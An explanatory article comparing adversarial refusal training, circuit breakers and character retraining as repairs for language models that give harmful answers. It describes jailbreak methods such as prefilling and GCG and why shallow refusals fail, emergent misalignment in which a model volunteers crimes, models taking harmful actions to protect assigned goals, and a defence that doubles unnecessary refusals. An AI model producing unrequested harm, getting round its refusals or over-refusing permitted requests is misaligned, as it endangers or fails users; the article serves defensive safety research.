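# Circuit breakers, deeper refusal training and character retraining: do they restore restraint or remove harmful dispositions in language models?

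## Three repairs and the diagnosis behind each

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with serious harm, but the training sometimes fails. When a language model (the program behind a chatbot) produces harmful text, they have three main ways to repair it. They can train it to refuse more robustly, disrupt the internal activity that produces harmful text (a technique known as circuit breakers), or retrain the character it presents to users. Each repair is based on a different diagnosis, and the diagnoses differ on whether the model merely failed to hold back or leaned toward harm in the first place.

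A model refuses to explain how to break into someone's house, but writes out the instructions when the user disguises the request. Perhaps its restraint failed: it had no leaning toward burglary, but whatever normally makes it refuse such a request did not work. Perhaps training left the ability intact and only added a refusal, so any way around the refusal would reach the ability. Or the character the model presents may itself favour harm, and the disguise allowed it to act on that. Nobody could tell from this transcript alone, because the instructions would read the same in every case.

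### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of books, web pages and code to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This stage produces a base model. To predict text well, the model has to learn about characters as well as grammar. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. A model needs some representation of David's motives to continue the story plausibly. The paper argues that base models learn in this way to simulate many characters, or personas.

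Developers turn a base model into an assistant by formatting text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and having the model continue the Assistant's lines. They then use further training, called post-training, to get the lines they want, by training the model to imitate good example answers and rewarding it for answers that people prefer.

Refusal training is the part of post-training in which examples and rewards favour declining harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, before and after safety training. On 330 harmful instructions, the base version gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, while the safety-trained version gave none. Most of the difference between the two versions lay in the first few tokens of the answer, which is one reason to suspect that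 the restraint is thin.

A trained model's *refusal mechanism* is whatever in it turns a harmful request into a refusal. A jailbreak is any input or change to the model that produces a harmful answer the refusal mechanism should have prevented. Researchers report the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with ordinary refusal training, complied with 12.4% of harmful requests without an attack and 91.2% under the most effective attack tested.

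### What researchers can see inside

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A *direction* is a pattern across those numbers, which the activations can match strongly or weakly. Researchers can strengthen or weaken the pattern to see how the output changes. If it changes as expected, the direction helps cause the output and isn't just a by-product.

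*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 paper, bears on the model that gave burglary instructions. It found that activations at one position in the prompt group by whether the request is harmful, while activations at a later position group by whether the model goes on to refuse. The two groupings do not always agree, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. This is what one would expect if restraint can fail by itself.

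The other finding is that models have *persona directions*, which are directions in their activations that track the character a model expresses and can shift it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, split the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4o into about 2.1 million simpler components and searched for those that best controlled harmful behaviour. The strongest of the ten they selected was a "toxic persona" direction. Adding it made the ordinary model behave maliciously, and subtracting it from models that had turned malicious suppressed the behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar directions in four open-weight models, and adding a single one produced harmful answers at rates of up to 62%. The assistant's normal character seems to have a persona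 direction too. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a model's position along it is somewhat fragile and can drift during natural conversations.

### Requested and unrequested harm

The burglary instructions are a case of *harmful compliance*, in which the user wanted something harmful and the model provided it. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user who needed money quickly asked the resulting model for ideas, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. This is *unrequested harm*, because the user had not asked for anything illegal. The broad kind of unrequested harm that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples is called *emergent misalignment*.

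Whether a harmful output suggests malice depends on whether the user asked for it. Marks and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers trained models on insecure code. The models became harmful well outside programming when the training prompts asked for ordinary code, but the same code had no such effect when the prompts openly asked for it to be insecure. Marks and colleagues argue that the first set of examples implies the Assistant is probably malicious, since it slips flaws into a user's program unasked, while the second implies it is following instructions.

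Test scores often combine the two kinds of harm. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that separates them better than most. It scores eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 test items. For four of the eight, including dangerous content and abuse, a refusal counts as a good response, so the score can worsen simply because a model has stopped refusing. EMERGE therefore records the refusal rate too, and it also checks whether the model has merely become less competent. Across eight models and thirteen sets of bad training data, the paper found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

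Near-total compliance with harmful requests can have more than one cause. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, compared models that complied with such requests almost without exception. They found that some models still judged the requests to be violations that a safe assistant should refuse, while others had largely lost that judgement.

### Ability and tendency

A model that can write burglary instructions need not be inclined to. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) puts the distinction plainly: a capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. (*Disposition* is another word for a propensity.) Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the two different mathematical shapes. For a capability, the chance of success on a task is

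P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one,

P ∝ σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

so that success is likely only when the tendency θ lies between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. Caution about break-ins works like this. With too little of it a model helps burglars, and with too much it turns away people who have locked themselves out.

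Romero-Alvarado and colleagues complain that existing tests of tendencies often accidentally measure ability or the refusal mechanism. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, show how easily this happens. They put Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, in situations where it had to do something harmful or lose a goal its instructions had assigned. The rate of harmful action is how often the model reaches a choice multiplied by how often it then picks the harmful option. When the model had to act over several steps in a simulated workplace, low rates came mostly from runs that never reached a choice, so it would have been wrong to read those rates as good character or successful refusal.

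There is also evidence that models produce harmful answers through a distinct mechanism, which a repair could in principle target. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Harmful compliance under jailbreaks dropped sharply, and most other skills survived. The altered models could still recognise a harmful request and explain its risks. However, a little training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so the knowledge behind them was still in the model.

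### A working definition of harmful intent

The third diagnosis, a harmful character, raises the question of intent. Here, a model has harmful intent to the extent that it chooses harm across situations, without being asked, and when the harm brings no other benefit. Researchers can test for this without settling whether the model is conscious.

Choice is the hardest part of this to test. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a criterion under which an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been going to happen anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the money had been coming to him anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would still have lit the fire if the car had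 been doomed anyway. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies the criterion to language models. A model tells a user who is having a heart attack to call an ambulance, but changes its advice if the user says one is already on its way, which indicates that the first answer was intended to get the user an ambulance. In the burglary case, a model that learned the break-in would happen with or without its help would presumably write the same instructions, since the user would still be asking for them, so by this criterion it did not intend the break-in.

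The harm must recur *across situations* because a model that answered at random would look cruel now and then. For this reason, Ward, Yang and colleagues credit a model with a trait only as far as it shows the trait consistently.

The phrase *without a request* excludes obedience, for the reason the insecure-code experiments show. *No other benefit* excludes harm as a means to something else. This is deliberately stricter than the definition Ward, MacDermott and colleagues use, under which an agent also intends the steps it takes toward its goal. The model Jaipersaud and Creager studied was more inclined to cause harm when the goal was more important and the harm was milder. Such a model may be dangerous, but it is trading harm against something it was instructed to protect. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* describes the purer case, spite, as an intrinsic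 motivation to frustrate what others want. An agent that punishes others is spiteful in this sense if it values the punishment for its own sake rather than as a deterrent.

The definition also excludes indifference. The essay *What is malevolence?* counts as malevolent both a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being and a failure to value it, but only the first counts as intent here. A model that gives careless medical advice because its training never made it careful has a serious fault, but not harmful intent.

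A *harmful disposition* is a stable tendency to choose or promote harm across situations, including when nobody asked for it, and whatever purpose the harm serves. *Disinhibition* is harm that occurs because the refusal mechanism fails or is absent, without an underlying tendency to seek harm. Behaviour alone may not show which one a model has, because role-play or a confused reading of instructions can look just like a real goal (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026, *Position*).

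### The repairs and what each diagnosis predicts

*Adversarial refusal training* trains a model to refuse even when researchers use inputs or internal disturbances designed to make it comply. The diagnosis behind it is that the model's restraint failed and that a stronger refusal mechanism would have worked.

Zou and colleagues introduced *circuit breakers*, which push a model's internal states away from those that produce harmful output, so that such output breaks off or degenerates. The assumption behind them is that the model can still produce harmful text, and that any new jailbreak could reach this ability.

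*Character retraining* changes the assistant's values, reasons and self-description. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a short list of first-person statements, trains the model toward answers that fit them, and also trains it on text in which it reflects on itself. Using character retraining as a repair presumes that the harm comes from the character. Companies also use it to shape everyday manners, and Anthropic made it a separate training stage with Claude 3, according to *Lecture 13* of the RLHF Book.

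If one diagnosis fully described a model, each repair should leave behind a characteristic pattern of harm. The table lists these predictions, which are inferences from the diagnoses, not experimental results. Later sections test them.

| If the fault is... | and the repair is... | requested harm that should remain | unrequested harm that should remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed restraint | Adversarial refusal training | Little, even under unfamiliar attacks | Little, as before the repair |
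| Failed restraint | Circuit breakers | Little, although the refusal mechanism stays weak | Little, as before the repair |
| Failed restraint | Character retraining | Most of it, unless the new character also refuses more reliably | Little, as before the repair |
| Intact ability | Adversarial refusal training | Harm under attacks that the training did not cover | Whatever there was before |
| Intact ability | Circuit breakers | Little under any attack | Little, where it depends on the same internal states |
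| Intact ability | Character retraining | Harm whenever an attack gets past the new character | Little in ordinary use, more when something shifts the character |
| Harmful character | Adversarial refusal training | Some, in forms that the training did not cover | Most of it, since there is no request to refuse |
| Harmful character | Circuit breakers | Little, in the kinds of content that the training covered | Harm that resembles ordinary help, such as bad medical advice |
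| Harmful character | Character retraining | Little, where attacks worked by bringing out the harmful character | Little, in familiar and unfamiliar situations alike |

Circuit breakers should reduce requested harm whichever diagnosis is right, so a low attack success rate after that repair is almost no evidence of what was wrong with the model. Unrequested harm after refusal training is much more informative, because there should be hardly any if the model had only lost its restraint, whereas most of it should remain if the model's character is harmful.

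Character retraining shows a similar contrast when users request harmful help. Maiya and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with different personas and asked them where to buy steroids. The caring, sarcastic and poetic versions all declined, each in its own tone. This is a small example, but it fits the expectation that a new character can change a model's manner considerably without much effect on its refusal mechanism.

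A model can have more than one fault, and then the remainders add up and no single row of the table fits. The last cell, where character retraining leaves little unrequested harm, also assumes that the retraining removed the disposition. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that behave well after a repair until a prompt contains certain cues, and then the old harm returns. A test without those cues would give such a model the same score as one whose character had changed.

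## The case for failed restraint: deeper and adversarial refusal training

The mildest explanation for the burglary instructions is that the model detected the request as harmful, but its refusal mechanism was too weak to stop the answer. If so, developers only have to strengthen that mechanism until it also works on disguised requests and on answers that have already begun to comply. They don't need to change the model's character or remove its knowledge of burglary.

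Researchers have tested both claims behind the diagnosis of failed restraint. The first is that models represent a request as harmful even when they comply with it. The second is that refusal depends on a very small part of the model's behaviour, mostly the first few words of an answer.

### Recognising harm without refusing it

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* offers the most direct evidence that recognition of harm and refusal can occur one without the other. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average on accepted instructions from the average on refused ones. Adding either direction to the activations of Llama-3-8B made the model refuse harmless requests, at rates of up to 94% for harmfulness and 100% for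 refusal, so counting refusals could not distinguish the two directions.

So the researchers instead asked the model, after each instruction, whether the instruction could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". The right reply to a harmless instruction is "No", which also sounds like a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement of the request, flipping its reply to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No", since it mostly just made the model say no.

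Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal high, as the diagnosis predicts. But persuasive rewording sometimes led the model to represent a harmful request as harmless. A stronger refusal mechanism would not have helped in those cases, because it would have had nothing to respond to. After training on 50 to 400 examples of harmful compliance, models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness signal barely moved.

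The paper also reports that the two directions are very different. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.1 in Llama-2. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found a similar figure in a small open model and took it to mean that refusal responds to something separate from harm. Kwon then withdrew that interpretation because the test prompts included many harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Models refuse many of these, so the supposed refusal direction partly reflected alarming vocabulary.

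Kwon then tested the effects of harm and vocabulary separately, using four groups of 120 prompts. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words. It also refused 59% of the harmless requests that sounded alarming and 8% of the other harmless ones. Refusal in this model therefore depends mainly on harm and secondarily on vocabulary. The best single direction Kwon found for predicting refusal scored 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used all the activations at once scored about 0.85. The decision to refuse seems to depend on many directions, at least in the Qwen models, so describing a single "refusal direction" is an oversimplification. The result of the experiment with "Certainly" and "No" still holds because it does not depend on the cosine.

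The failed-restraint diagnosis requires only that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Kwon tested this with *prefilling*, an attack that supplies the start of the model's answer. Refusals by Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 100% to 3%. A probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) scored the requests the model now accepted at 0.975 for harm, against 0.966 for requests it had refused. Kwon points out that this result is partly built into the test, because the model processes the request before the answer begins. But it does show that the model's compliance was not due to representing the requests as less harmful.

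Such an opening works mostly by giving the model text to continue, and less by suppressing its restraint. Kwon ran the same test on a base model, which has no trained restraint to suppress. Cutting the connections from the early part of the answer back to its opening reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while cutting equally strong connections elsewhere left it at 64%. With the connections cut, the safety-trained version shifted probability toward refusal about eight times as much as the base model did, so a smaller part of the effect does come from safety training. Most of these experiments used models with under 4 billion parameters, although the base-model result also held at 7 billion.

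### A refusal a few tokens deep

If harmful answers are mostly ordinary continuation, a model's safety depends heavily on how its answers start. Qi and colleagues measured this in 2024. They paired each of their 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer, and compared how the safety-trained and base versions of a model would continue at every position in it. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities:

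D(k) = Σ P(v) · ln[P(v) / Q(v)]

Here k is the position in the answer, and the sum runs over every token v that could come next. P(v) is the probability the safety-trained model gives to v, given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and Q(v) is the base model's probability for v given the same text. If both models give every token the same probability, D(k) is 0.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two continuations are possible, refusing and helping. At the first token the safety-trained model refuses with probability 0.99 and the base model with probability 0.20. The divergence is

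0.99 · ln(0.99/0.20) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.80) ≈ 1.54.

Five harmful tokens later, the safety-trained model turns back to refusal with probability 0.10 and the base model with probability 0.05:

0.10 · ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.95) ≈ 0.02.

By this point safety training has made almost no difference. The model still looks very safe in an ordinary test, because it starts a harmful answer only about 1% of the time and continues 90% of those, for a total of about 0.9%. But if anything gets the answer past its opening, the chance of harm is 90%.

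Real models showed this pattern. In both Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. The safety-trained version of Llama-2 began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that alone cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training could get most of its effect by teaching the model to start one.

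Qi and colleagues attribute this shortcut to the training examples. People who write example answers don't start to explain how to commit a burglary and then refuse halfway through. Training by reward rarely covers this case either, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical explanation. In training, a token changes the model only to the extent that the model had not already predicted it. After "I cannot", the rest of the refusal is easy to predict, so the model learns little from it. They prove that if the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position (how strongly they respond to changes in the parameters) is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. At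 ε = 0.5 the limit is C, and at ε = 0.005 it is a tenth of that. In the models they measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the first tokens but settled at around 0.5, so the proof describes a tendency rather than an exact law. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive training signal from many positions at once.

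### Teaching a model to recover

The repair that Qi and colleagues proposed was to supply the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama-2-7B to produce the refusal after the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k was 0, which is ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The resulting text is odd, as it breaks off in the middle of an instruction and apologises. The training minimised

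0.2 · E[−log π(r | x, h≤k)] + 0.8 · E[−log π(y′ | x′)],

where π is the model's probability, E an average over examples, x a harmful request, h≤k the start of the harmful answer and r the refusal. In the second term, x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the answer the model gave to it before the repair. That term keeps the model from forgetting how to be useful.

Recovery training raised the divergence at later positions, as intended. In the invented example, a repaired model might return to refusing at the sixth token with probability 0.90 instead of 0.10, which would raise the divergence there from 0.02 to about 2.38. The success rate of prefilling with five harmful tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8% after the repair, and with forty tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Success under GCG, an automated search for prompts that make a model comply, fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%. General usefulness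 declined slightly, with the win rate against a reference model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Later training schemes strengthen the effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much safety training lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction was 3.3 under a baseline method and 9.0 under staged training. The baseline therefore made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, and staged training made it about 8,000 times less likely.

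Deeper refusal training has limits. Lyu and colleagues showed that a model can slide back into a harmful answer even after a long stretch of refusal. They argue that it needs to be able to recover wherever harmful text appears. They suggest finding the point where the current model is most likely to continue the harm, and training it to recover from there.

### Training against an attacker

Lyu and colleagues' proposal is a form of adversarial training, which sets up a contest between the model and an attacker. For adversarial refusal training it has the form

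min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, r) ].

The attacker looks for the change δ to a harmful request x that makes the refusal r least likely, and so maximises the loss L. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise this worst-case loss, and the two steps repeat. If refusal fails only because the mechanism has gaps, repeatedly finding gaps and training against them should eventually help to close them.

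Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, built a version of this called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2. They used GCG to generate the attacks. Because GCG takes 20 minutes for a single prompt, they reused a pool of 180 attack prompts, refining eight of them against the current model in each round. They then trained the model with two losses, one that lowered the probability of the harmful answer and one that raised the probability of a fixed refusal, and included ordinary conversations to keep it useful. Every 50 rounds they replaced a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

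R2D2 worked very well against GCG, the attack used in its training. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against the safety-trained Llama-2-7B. Mazeika and colleagues reported smaller gains against attacks unlike GCG and suggested that training might need to include several kinds of attack. Zou and colleagues later ran a wider set of tests on the R2D2 model, which is based on Mistral-7B, and on a version of Mistral-7B with ordinary refusal training. The table gives attack success rates from ten tests.

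| Attack | Ordinary refusal training | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful requests) | 57.8% | 16.5% |
| GCG, the attack in R2D2's training | 88.7% | 7.8% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% |
| TAP-T | 85.8% | 68.7% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% |

The models also differ in the rest of their training, so R2D2 may not account for all of the improvement. After R2D2, GCG, the attack used in training, almost never succeeded, but TAP-T still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. The model also complied more often with plain harmful requests than with the same kind of request under GCG, so it seems to have learned partly to recognise GCG's prompts and only partly to refuse harmful requests.

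A defender of the diagnosis can reply that the attacker was too narrow. There are endless ways to word a request, and R2D2 practised against one style. Latent adversarial training tries to get round this by letting the attacker disturb the model's activations directly, without having to find words that would produce the disturbance. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into an early part f, which turns text into activations, and a later part g, which turns activations into output. The developer's problem is

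min over θ of Σ L(g(f(x) + δ), y),

where y is the refusal. The attacker chooses δ to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), where ỹ is a particular harmful answer, and the size of δ has an upper limit. This is not quite the earlier contest, because the attacker aims for one specific bad result and not for whatever makes the refusal least likely. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the less specific kind of attacker gave much worse protection against some attacks.

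They disturbed four layers of the model at once, and only at the tokens of the request. They hoped that, because activations represent things more abstractly than words do, one disturbance could stand in for many different prompts. They tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, combined with related training that disturbs the model's input layer. Prefilling succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original model, 13.5% after further refusal training without an attacker, and 6.8% after the combined adversarial training. For PAIR the figures were 8.9%, 14.3% and 3.3%, so refusal training without an attacker made the model more vulnerable to it. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

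On Llama-2 the combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. However, Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that got past the Llama-3 version. They also tried latent adversarial training on planted backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour.

### Refusal at any depth

The best evidence that restraint survives in a misbehaving model comes from a method that needs no retraining. In a chat model's input, a short marker shows where the assistant's turn begins, and in refusal training the refusals come directly after that marker. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted the marker again in the middle of harmful answers, and the models often stopped and refused.

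To see how much this helps, they first tested how far into a harmful answer existing models would still refuse, using answers thousands of tokens long. With 500 tokens of harmful text already written, Gemma-2-9B refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases. A version with Qi and colleagues' recovery training refused in 47% to 61%, depending on the set of requests, and the original model with the extra marker refused in 79% to 94%. Recovery training made little difference when an attack worked through the request instead of the opening of the answer. AutoDAN, one such attack, succeeded 94% of the time against the retrained Gemma and 92% against the original.

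The method makes a temporary copy of the answer every 100 tokens or so, adds the marker and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the method stops the real answer. A second version trains a probe on the activations at the marker and stops the answer when the probe detects harm. It caught nearly all harmful answers, even 2,500 tokens in. Only the first version provides evidence about restraint, because it relies on the model's own refusal. The probe stops the answer whether or not the model would have refused, so its results are evidence only about whether the model recognizes harm.

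Recognition of harm was also much more durable than refusal. Fifty steps of further training on harmless instructions cut the retrained Gemma's refusals from 90% to 10% when 100 tokens of harmful text were already in place. After 1,000 such steps, the probe on the original model still stopped over 99% of harmful answers at that depth. This roughly fits the diagnosis, in which the model recognizes harm whether or not it refuses.

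If refusal acts mainly at the start of an answer, developers could also improve what the model writes there. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to begin every reply by assessing what the user wants and committing to either comply or refuse, before writing the answer. During training, they rewarded the model when its decision matched the known nature of the conversation. The paper also reports a new measurement of where safety training changes a model's output. The trained model diverged from its pre-training-run version throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision, and the difference faded afterwards.

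On Llama-3.1-8B, the training raised the share of safe replies to attacks spread over several messages from 59.9% to 90.4%. Attacks written by people were harder to stop, and the share of safe replies to them rose from 38.0% to 58.5%. But unnecessary refusals also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% on one set of harmless questions that sound alarming. Removing the decision step reduced safety on every test, even with the assessment still in place. When Ma and colleagues overwrote the decision after the model had made it, the safety of the reply changed accordingly. Training also made the replies somewhat safer, but most of the protection came from the choice to refuse.

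### What a stronger refusal leaves open

These experiments make a good case that refusals are shallow and that developers can deepen them. They don't show that a model which now refuses reliably had nothing else wrong with it. A refusal that holds 500 tokens into an answer stops harmful text that someone requested, and it would stop that text whether the model was indifferent to the harm or inclined towards it.

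Studies of where refusal sits inside a model also support the failed-restraint view. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that copying parts of a safety-trained model into a counterpart without that training carried over much of the refusal. Copying the MLP layers, which process each token separately, restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal of malicious requests as copying the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. Researchers disagree about the location. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) describes earlier work that traced safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads, which are small components of the attention layers, while Kwon could not selectively remove refusal by disabling any single head or layer. But if developers can transplant refusal, a model can gain it while keeping most of its other weights and any tendencies they carry.

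*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) suggests why so much of the model stays the same. It found that training a model to be less toxic made small changes across all its layers. This is probably because such training usually penalises the model for moving far from its original predictions, which protects the abilities it learned earlier.

The pattern of failures also fits poorly with the diagnosis of failed restraint. If restraint were the only fault, adversarial training should have left little harm even under unfamiliar attacks. But R2D2's protection fell sharply outside the attack it was trained against, as one would expect if the model could still produce harmful text when attacked in new ways. Latent adversarial training did better, but Sheshadri and colleagues themselves start from the view that ordinary training suppresses unwanted abilities without removing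 them. The extra marker is the strongest evidence for failed restraint, since it brought back refusals that the model already had. The two diagnoses are compatible, however, because a model can have a working but badly placed refusal mechanism and still be able to produce harmful text.

A harmful character is harder to rule out, because these methods hardly affect harm that nobody requested. In Qi and colleagues' recovery training, the refusal term uses only harmful requests, and the other term trains the model to repeat its own earlier answers to harmless instructions. Suppose a developer applied this training to the GPT-4o model that had learned from incorrect car advice and suggested robbing a bank to someone short of money. The refusal term would teach it to refuse requests for help with a robbery. But if the training set included a harmless question about making money quickly, the other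 term would teach it to keep suggesting bank robbery.

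## The case for disrupting harmful output: circuit breakers

Refusal training, however deep, leaves a model able to write burglary instructions and relies on the model refusing to do so. Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers to address this weakness. In their account, refusal training adds states in which the model refuses, and the model normally enters them when a request is harmful. But the states that produce harmful text remain, and an attack that gets past the refusal can reach them.

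Circuit breakers work on the output instead of the request. People can ask for burglary instructions in endless ways, but the instructions vary much less. If the model passes through similar internal states whenever it writes them, developers can disrupt those states without knowing which attack will lead there. The length of a harmful answer also helps the defender. An attacker may need to influence only the first few words to get past a refusal, but useful instructions run to hundreds of tokens, and a circuit breaker can disrupt the answer at any of them.

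### Representation rerouting

The training method, *representation rerouting*, compares a fixed original model with a copy that has small added sets of trainable parameters, called adapters. Both models process the same text. Training aims to make the copy's activations unlike the original's on harmful text and to keep them the same on all other text.

The harmful texts make up the *circuit breaker set*. Zou and colleagues used an uncensored language model to write short harmful requests and answers in many categories, then removed examples that closely matched their test questions. The *retain set* holds ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound alarming, which the copy should keep processing as before. For Llama-3, which already refused well, they added refusals to the retain set so that training would not damage the refusal mechanism.

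Llama-3's good refusals also made rerouting harder, because rerouting has to act on the states in which a model produces harm, and a model that has just read a harmful request may be in a refusing state instead. Zou and colleagues addressed this by deleting harmful requests from the circuit breaker set and keeping the harmful answers. A model that reads burglary instructions without a preceding question has no request to refuse, so its activations should be closer to those of a model whose refusal has already failed. Adding such texts lowered average attack success across six tests from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but made the model less capable.

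For a harmful text, let h be the original model's activations and h′ the copy's. The rerouting loss is

L_reroute = ReLU(cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖).

The cosine measures whether the two sets of activations point the same way, and ReLU turns any negative number into zero. Suppose activations consist of only two numbers, and the original model's are h = (3, 4). The table shows the loss for several activations that training might produce in the copy.

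| Copy's activations h′ | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3), at a right angle | 0 | 0 |
| (8, −6), same direction but twice as long | 0 | 0 |
| (3, −4), beyond a right angle | −0.28 | 0 |

The loss reaches zero when the new activation pattern is at a right angle to the original, and it stays at zero for wider angles, so training stops turning the pattern further. Without ReLU, training would keep turning it towards (−3, −4), which is the original pattern with its sign reversed and so carries the same information. The loss doesn't depend on the pattern's length, although Zou and colleagues found that activations often grew much larger when the circuit breaker activated.

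The loss doesn't specify what the new state should mean. In two dimensions, only two directions are at right angles to a given one, but Llama-3-8B uses 4,096 numbers for each token, which leaves a 4,095-dimensional space to choose from. The later layers usually haven't learned to process a state picked from that space, so the text tends to become incoherent. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) show both safeguards at work by asking the published circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 directly for five harmful texts. It politely refused four of them, and its fifth reply broke down after a few words into repeated fragments. Zou and colleagues mention that developers could instead steer harmful states towards refusal, but they left that for later work.

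The retain loss is the distance between the two versions' activations on a harmless text:

L_retain = ‖h − h′‖.

If the original has (1, 2) and the copy has (1.3, 2.4), the loss is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Unlike the rerouting loss, it penalises any change, in length as well as direction.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two, and the weights change as it goes on:

L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_reroute + α(t/2T) · L_retain.

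Here t is the current step, T the total number of steps, and α a constant, which was 10 for Llama-3. Rerouting starts with nearly all the weight. This is safe at first because the copy begins identical to the original, so there is no damage to undo. Halfway through, the rerouting weight is 7.5 and the retain weight is 2.5. With a rerouting loss of 0.6 and a retain loss of 0.5, the total is 7.5 · 0.6 + 2.5 · 0.5 = 5.75. At the end both weights are 5, so preserving ordinary behaviour counts as much as disrupting harm.

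Circuit-breaker training takes little compute. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at two of the model's layers for 150 steps of 16 examples each, which took 20 minutes on one processor.

### Results on text and actions

Zou and colleagues evaluated the method with the ten kinds of test they had used on R2D2, none of which was part of the training. MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10, and the Open LLM score averages six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

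| Measure | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers | Mistral-7B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |
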